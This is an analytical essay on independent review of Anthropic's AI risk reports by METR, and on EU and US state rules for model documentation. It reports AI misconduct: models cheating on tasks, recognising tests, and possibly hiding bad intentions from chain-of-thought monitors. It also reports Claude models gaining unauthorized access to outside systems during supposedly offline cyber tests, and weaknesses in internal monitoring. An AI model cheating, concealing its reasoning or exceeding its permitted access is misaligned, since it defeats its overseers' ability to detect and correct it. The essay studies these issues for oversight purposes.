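Anthropic's risk reports, unlike model and system cards, also cover models that only its own staff use. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company plans to publish one every three to six months. The policy only requires Anthropic to "work towards" a practice of seeking outside review, so it could still publish a report that no outsider has reviewed.

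Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses eight numbered claims to make its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about should do little harm. Anthropic then lists ways the argument could fail, for instance if models recognize tests more often than it believes. Reviewers can accept or reject each claim separately, which is harder to do with a model or system card's long list of results.

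Risk reports can also reveal problems that outlast any one release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one from the August report. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Most of the press led instead with the disclosure that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) highlighted other admissions, including an episode in which unrestricted AI agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

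### What METR sees and what it may publish

METR signs a nondisclosure agreement, usually receives the report without redactions, along with a critique by another team at Anthropic, and then asks questions. For its first review, METR also saw sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and Anthropic let it talk to Apollo Research, which had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4.

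METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and that Anthropic had not penalized the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. METR could not publish the answers, so it tried to test them another way, by interviewing Anthropic employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

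METR judges redactions by four criteria:

- how much Anthropic removed, and of what kind
- whether the stated reasons are sound
- whether the redactions balance the company's interests against the public's
- whether the missing text matters to any of METR's disagreements

METR then grades the main claims on how good the reasoning is, whether the information is adequate and whether METR agrees. METR calls a problem critical only if it would probably change the report's main conclusion.

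Anthropic had the right to check the first review before publication, which METR understood was only to prevent leaks. For the next three reviews, Anthropic had an explicit right to veto publication, but all three were published. During at least two of them, METR was free to say publicly that it was working on a review, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. This gave Anthropic a reason not to use its veto, though a company could still press for milder wording. METR said it aimed to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

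### The pilot report of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations Anthropic might later take on. They considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. A model could, for example, deliberately do poor safety research, hide a flaw in code or poison the training data of its successors. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

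Anthropic based its case mainly on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts the first and mostly accepts the other two.

METR's main objection was that a model might act on a simple bad intention without writing it down. Training could teach a model to cheat, or to recognize a test, by something like instinct, and monitors that read the chain of thought would then find nothing. METR still considered this unlikely in Opus 4 and thought the model too limited to do much damage.

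The objection depended partly on whether Anthropic's training had penalized the model for writing about bad intentions, since such pressure can teach a model to hide them. Anthropic first answered on the checklist that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's first answer may have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who accepted it would have passed the mistake on to the public.

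An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed or answered many of these and METR added some new ones, leaving three significant issues and nine minor ones in the published version. METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

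### Claude Opus 4.6 and sabotage

In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of the same kind. It added that it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two major objections. The first is that Anthropic's alignment tests may not have been sensitive enough. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognize many of the artificial scenarios, and it knew of misbehavior that the tests had not caught. While measuring the models' abilities, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR marked itself "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.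 It fully or mostly accepted the other three main claims.

METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and the next review focused on that survey.

Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR. It said that its tests of how well the model could carry out a secret side task had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This information, which was not in the public report, made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

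Anthropic redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought all five redactions were justified, though it said Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. During the publication check, METR also reworded a minor point to reveal less about changes in training.

After seeing a draft of the review, Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended the one based on the original. That was sensible, since a review of only the revised report would have made Anthropic's unaided work look better than it was.

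### A survey of 16 employees

METR then reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, and that the danger from automating research in any field was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on the survey.

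The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. But three had at first thought the model could likely do the job within three months, and two had thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

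In March, METR had repeated the claim that all five changed their answers. While preparing the new review, it learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) said that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer. One answer out of 16 would not have changed the overall picture much, but the error still matters because an outside reviewer with access to private material missed it the first time.

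METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes larger problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every participant had believed the chance was 40%, which is not very low, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result.

A heading above the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which could also have steered people's answers. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more danger, and this could have skewed the results. METR had no reason to think the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on employees, but it had seen only summaries of them. It also doubted that employees could judge such things well, because its trials with software developers had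 made it skeptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because progress could become dramatically faster without full automation. For example, AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze all the results while people only chose the direction of research.

METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because Opus 4.6 had done poorly enough in METR's own tests and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

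### Two reviews of the August report

METR published separate reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that will weaken as the models improve, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

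The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Redactions also mattered more than they had for Opus 4.6. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, because an account of what monitors miss could help someone evade monitoring. Still, anyone who read only the public version would have got too favorable a view. Anthropic left this criticism in the review, although it could have removed it.

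METR had a private version of the report and extensive additional data for its November review of the other section. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days after the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, and the review may have contributed to that statement.

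With more access, METR also learned more that it could not publish. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. The redacted material included an analysis of what might stop AI progress from accelerating further, which is probably what an outside forecaster would most want to know.

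### Correct conclusions and supported conclusions

| Review | What METR worked from | METR's view of the conclusion | Main weakness it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, checklist, one interview | Agreed | A model might act on bad aims without writing them down |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to questions | Agreed | Tests might miss misbehavior; few limits shown on the model's ability |
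| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, monitoring results, earlier material | Agreed because of outside evidence | The survey could not support the conclusion |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Agreed as a best guess | The methods might not detect a higher risk |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Private report and extensive other data | Agreed | The models may have crossed the early warning threshold |

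Reviewers agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion every time, but they often found the argument for it inadequate. The clearest example is the May review, in which METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 but thought the report alone should not have convinced anyone.

The difference matters most before a release, when a company cannot yet cite months of uneventful public use to justify its decision. Such use is also weak evidence about the next model. By the time the May review appeared, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the report nor its review applied to that model. If Anthropic had used an equally weak survey to clear Mythos, there would have been no comparable public record to support the decision.

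A simple calculation shows how much depends on the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a company's report always calls a safe model safe. If the report also calls 80% of dangerous models safe, a reassuring report lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to about 8%:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.08

If the report misses only 10% of dangerous models, the chance falls to about 1%:

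(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.01

In both cases the report will usually be right, because most of the models are safe. Readers therefore can't tell which kind of report a company writes from the fact alone that its past reports were correct. This makes METR's doubt in October about whether Anthropic would detect a higher risk more serious than METR's agreement with the rating might suggest.

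### What access beyond documents adds

When METR reviews a risk report, Anthropic has already chosen the claims and most of the evidence. In early 2026 METR instead did its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concerns rogue deployment, in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control.

Cards are poorly suited to this subject because they mostly describe models that a company is about to release, whereas its staff already use these agents. Meta's participation was also a change, since the company had published no quantitative results from its dangerous-capability tests as of July 2025. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, so readers can see most of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

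Preparing for outside scrutiny can also turn up problems before the reviewers have read anything. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

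The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In March, METR had counted the lack of major incidents in public use in that model's favor. This was still true because the incident occurred in testing, but Anthropic found it only seven months later. A lack of known incidents is reassuring only if someone has looked for them thoroughly. In its first review, METR had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

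Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but kept the right to make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted text.

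### Grading audits by how much they can establish

When a reviewer is reported to have agreed with a company, as in "METR agreed", the public may not notice whether three people read a report or a team spent months inside the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* to address this problem. The levels range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous verification of a company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers in general and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

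METR's early reviews were far from the highest level. They depended on Anthropic's honesty in answering questions, and a company that wanted to deceive METR could have given it false figures. The interviews with employees were a modest attempt to reduce this dependence.

Anthropic uses its own scale, which has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the first, so Anthropic could still block publication of its review. Readers can see from the tier how much freedom an evaluator had, but Anthropic assigns the tiers. Levels defined by outsiders would make it easier to compare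 companies.

### Independence, cost and confidentiality

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts people from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially, but friendships are harder to rule out in a small field.

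These ties have not stopped METR from publishing criticism. It said that one report's evidence was inadequate and that another report made monitoring look too good. A reviewer with no friends at Anthropic might have been harsher, or might have lacked the expertise to notice the problems. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time unless a law requires the audit.

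Six people are also very few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicted that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both work for companies that sell security services, and neither appears to have inspected METR's work.

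Reviews are also slow. The pilot took about ten weeks. METR spent more than seven weeks on the automated research section of the February report before it sent Anthropic its final drafts. Its last review of the August report came out almost four months after the July 15 cutoff. More staff would help, but few people have the necessary skills, and AI companies want to hire them too.

Every outsider with access could leak secrets. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, partly for this reason. Reviewers are also targets for hackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information. It called both incidents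 near-misses and increased its spending on security.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, questions whether audits should come first. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor needs settled methods and standard claims to check, and that research on losing control of AI has neither. If a few reviewers judge secret evidence in private, other researchers cannot learn from it or develop better standards. The 16-person survey supports Cotra's point, because anyone who knows how surveys work could have spotted the problem with the 50% option if Anthropic had published the questions. But publishing some evidence would help attackers or competitors, so more openness could reduce but not end the need for confidential reviews.

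METR has found more faults in Anthropic's risk reports than in any other company's, partly because Anthropic has submitted more reports for review. Anthropic's competitors may rely on equally weak surveys that no outsider has seen. A government that ranked developers by the number of published criticisms would penalize Anthropic for giving reviewers the evidence.

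## Laws that make documentation compulsory

Anthropic can end an outside review at any time, and until 2026 an American company that released a model without a card usually broke only a voluntary promise. Laws in Europe and the United States now limit companies' freedom to do either. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in Europe. California's law on frontier developers has applied since January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

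### The European code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models for the authorities and to give information about them to companies that build products on them. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, as the law firm Kennedys explains. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties, but developers may choose another. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

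The code's transparency chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), comes with a Model Documentation Form that covers the model's size and design, its license and intended uses, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training took. Developers commit to giving relevant information to companies that build on the model, and to the Commission's AI Office when it asks. The AI Office can therefore obtain many of the facts that companies were least willing to give the Stanford index, but developers do not have to make the form public.

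The Safety and Security Model Report is closer to a system card. Only the most advanced models need one, and the Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training used more than 10^25 operations. In the report, the developer describes the model, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, sets out its tests and safeguards, and includes any reports by outside evaluators. The developer should send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but may take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report first. It has to publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A developer could therefore follow the code by sending the AI Office a full report and putting a few pages on its website.

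In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's documentation and copyright rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Bertuzzi expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and noted that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

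Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the code scored slightly higher in the 2025 transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The code probably caused little of this difference, because the index covered models released before the code existed. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

The Act's rules on these models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before the rules began have until 2027 to comply. As of early December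 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to produce much public record of their use.

### What the three states require

The three American laws share most of their wording. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers release their models nationwide.

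The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. In its report, a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A model card or system card that includes this information satisfies the reporting requirement.

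Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A developer can therefore meet the legal minimum without reporting on bias, flattery or false statements, which many voluntary cards cover.

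| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations for the Model Report | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Public at release | Summary of training content; sometimes a summary of the Model Report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report with machine-readable summaries |
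| Sent to officials | Full Model Report; other documentation on request | Summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

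All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of text they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

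OpenAI defended the missing GPT-4.1 card by saying that the model was not at the frontier, which is partly a matter of opinion. The state laws settle some disputes of this kind by setting a fixed threshold for the computing power used to train a model. But few companies publish how much they used, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. California's law asks the state's Department of Technology to consider this problem when it reviews the definitions each year. The laws also leave "substantially modified" undefined and let each large developer explain in its own framework how it decides whether a model meets that description.

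The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a frontier model's parameters is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The four incidents in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests would probably not have qualified, although they revealed a good deal about how Anthropic contained its models.

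A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish a transparency report, but the main penalty clauses in the three laws apply only to large developers. A large developer can be fined for a missing or false report only if a state attorney general decides to sue.

New York's law, in the version published by the New York State Senate (2026), creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the system, and large developers pay its costs. They must file a statement of their owners and contacts every two years or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. The office can also require companies to report or publish more than the law lists, so it could require fuller cards without another law being passed.

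### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

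The auditor's report covers whether the company has substantially complied with the law, any material deviations, its internal controls and the auditor's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois officials also get only the redacted copy, so they depend on the auditor to have reviewed the redacted parts properly.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. The law goes only part of the way, because auditors check compliance with the statute and the company's own framework but are not required to retest models. A company with undemanding thresholds could pass every year. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR addressed the harder question of whether the evidence supported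 the company's conclusion about danger.

Missing an audit carries a fine, so a developer cannot stop having audits the way Anthropic could stop inviting METR. But the developer can choose a more lenient auditor the following year. The law requires auditors to be competent in frontier safety, and few organizations are. Its ban on financial interests does not cover social ties.

### One release under four sets of rules

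Suppose an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue releases a model on March 1, 2028, when all the duties above will be in force unless the laws change. The company used 3 × 10^26 operations to train the model, sells it in Europe and all three states, and has signed the whole European code.

| When | Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Safety framework | The public, under the state laws; the AI Office |
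| Before release | Statement of owners and contacts | New York and Illinois |
| By March 1 | Transparency report, probably as part of a system card | The public, under all three state laws |
| By March 1 | Summary of training content | The public, under the AI Act |
| By March 1 | Safety and Security Model Report | The AI Office |
| From March 1 | Relevant parts of the model documentation | Companies building on the model; the AI Office on request |
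| About every three months | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California, New York and Illinois, in confidence |
| Once a year | Audit report | The company, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to Illinois |

If the company learned of a critical safety incident on May 10, it would have to tell New York and Illinois by May 13 and California by May 25. The European deadline would depend on the kind of harm.

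One well-planned system card could satisfy the three states at release. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, to help others verify claims about the model. That format would make it easier to find the same information in many cards, though companies could still use different tests and thresholds. The AI Office would receive the fullest account of the release, and most of it could stay confidential.

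### What changed in 2026

Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law shortly before the law took effect. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go beyond the law's requirements. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own compliance framework, so a company has reason to put its firmest promises in that framework and its more ambitious ones elsewhere. A misleading statement about the voluntary policy could still be illegal if it concerned catastrophic risk.

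Companies began publishing cards more promptly, but the law does not fully explain the change. Google and xAI were already publishing promptly in November 2025, six weeks before SB 53 took effect. They may have been preparing for the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in September, or responding to criticism of their earlier delays.

The law explains the growing length of cards even less. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card that thezvi found thin, and California's requirements had not changed when the company published fuller cards in the autumn. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, just before OpenAI and Google published their long documents, but the European code does not require most of that material to be public.

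In the best-known allegation of a breach, reported by Fortune in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but read it as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

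The dispute shows that a published framework gives outsiders a definite standard to hold a company to. Before 2026, critics could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word. They still could not sue, however, and OpenAI's defense centered on its own judgment of the model's autonomy.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity partners on September 30, before its card appeared. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Argon is above the threshold, the report seems to have been due on September 30 if the partners were mainly looking for flaws in their own software, but not if they were mainly testing the model. Google could also have published the required facts outside the card.

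Outsiders can see little of what regulators have done with the documents. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting on incidents by January 1, 2027, but will combine and anonymize the information. New York will begin reporting in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Even then, readers may not learn whether a filing led an official to question a company or warn anyone.

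### Models used only inside companies

The state laws count a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. A company can therefore use a powerful model in its own research for months without publishing anything about it. OpenAI would not have had to publish a transparency report for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it canceled before release. Companies must send officials a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the quality of the assessment limits what officials can learn from the summary.

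European rules have a similar gap. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the rules for general-purpose models do not apply to a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. When a developer releases a model, the code requires the Model Report to describe how the company has used it, including in developing other models.

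Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. They propose questions about what the models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. A company short of time should answer four questions first:

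- Which worrying behaviors does it monitor, and what will it do if it sees one?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially useful because the answer is a number that outsiders can track over time. If human experts reviewed 90% of changes in one quarter and 40% in the next, readers would know that the company was relying much more on its models, even if its description of its safeguards had not changed.

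Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in each system card, because much internal work is unrelated to any particular release. The public would get a general account, and regulators or trusted reviewers would get the details. Outside review can also improve safeguards. In one case they cite, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

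Publishing some of this information could make rivals less secure. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to automated research, competitors might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would give such figures to regulators privately. Private disclosure may slow a race between companies, but it would give a foreign government that suspects a rival of racing ahead no information to correct its guess.

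They also concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record can be used against them later. This may be too optimistic when a company describes a model that nobody outside has seen. Employees are the most likely to notice a false report. California and Illinois bar developers from punishing safety staff who tell the authorities about a violation or a serious danger, but New York's act has no such protection.

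### How much a penalty adds

All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers can be fined for them. This should make cards more believable, because lying now costs more than it did. The maximum fine is small, however. In the earlier invented example, a reputation for care was worth $10 million to a careless developer and a card cost $2 million to produce. If a $1 million fine were the only other cost, a false card would still bring a gain of $7 million, even if the developer were certain to be caught:

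10 − 2 − 1 = 7

Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit could expose internal documents that do more damage than the fine. European fines are also much larger. For the imagined company, 3% of its $2 billion in revenue would be $60 million.

The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exception could protect an honest mistake such as Anthropic's miscounted survey answer. Without the exception, companies would have more reason to avoid publishing uncertain results.

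Companies can also reduce their legal risk by saying less. The blackmail test in the Claude Opus 4 card and the list of early misbehavior by Mythos Preview went beyond the summaries that SB 53 now requires. A cautious lawyer might advise leaving out such details, or replacing a firm promise in a safety framework with a vague one that is harder to break. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on the wording of a framework, which gives companies a reason to follow that advice. The long cards of autumn 2026 suggest that the largest developers have not yet cut their disclosures to the legal minimum.

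The laws do not apply to most models on Hugging Face. Chae and colleagues note that European and Californian duties to disclose safety risks apply mainly above the computing thresholds, which many open-weight models do not reach. Users of those models depend on what the developer chose to document.

Confidential filings could also replace public ones. A company that already sends full reports to Brussels and quarterly summaries to three states may see less reason to publish its own account. Customers, researchers and foreign governments might then know less than they did in 2023, even though regulators would know more. Anthropic's redacted risk reports show that a company can inform both groups, but none of the four sets of rules requires companies to publish that much.

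## Written declarations between rivals, in arms control and in AI

Rival governments have exchanged written declarations about their weapons and laboratories for decades, even though they cannot fine each other for a false report as they could fine a company. Two of these exchanges help show whether documents reassure parties that have reason to distrust each other. The annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are not routinely checked, while the Vienna Document, an agreement on military openness in Europe, combines exchanged data with inspections.

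### Biological declarations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. Britain's draft had provided for on-site inspections. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union removed this provision when they negotiated the final text.

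Members later tried to recover part of this loss. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", and the first reports date from 1987. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists what the forms now cover, including laboratories, biodefense programs, disease outbreaks, past weapons programs and vaccine plants. Each government's report on the previous year is due by April 15. These reports closely resemble system cards because the author describes its own work and no inspector checks it afterward.

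Many of the convention's 189 members don't file reports. The most that have filed in one year is 113, or about 60%, and 108 had filed in 2025 by September 12. Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC confidence-building measures* that fewer than half of the members filed in any year until 2021. They also point to restricted access to many reports, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis.

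Governments can disagree even about who has filed. The U.S. State Department (2025) wrote in April that Iran had submitted only two reports since 2011, in 2016 and 2021. The convention's support unit, which manages the exchange, contradicts this by listing Iran among the countries that filed in at least three of the past five years.

When diplomats discussed the reports in Geneva in August 2025, they had to weigh detail against participation. More detailed forms would tell readers more but take longer to fill in, so fewer countries might file. Writers of cards would recognize this trade-off. Bhutan's delegate thought small states lacked the resources to file rather than the will. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), delegates also accepted that the reports can encourage compliance but are not designed to assess it.

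### The hidden Soviet program

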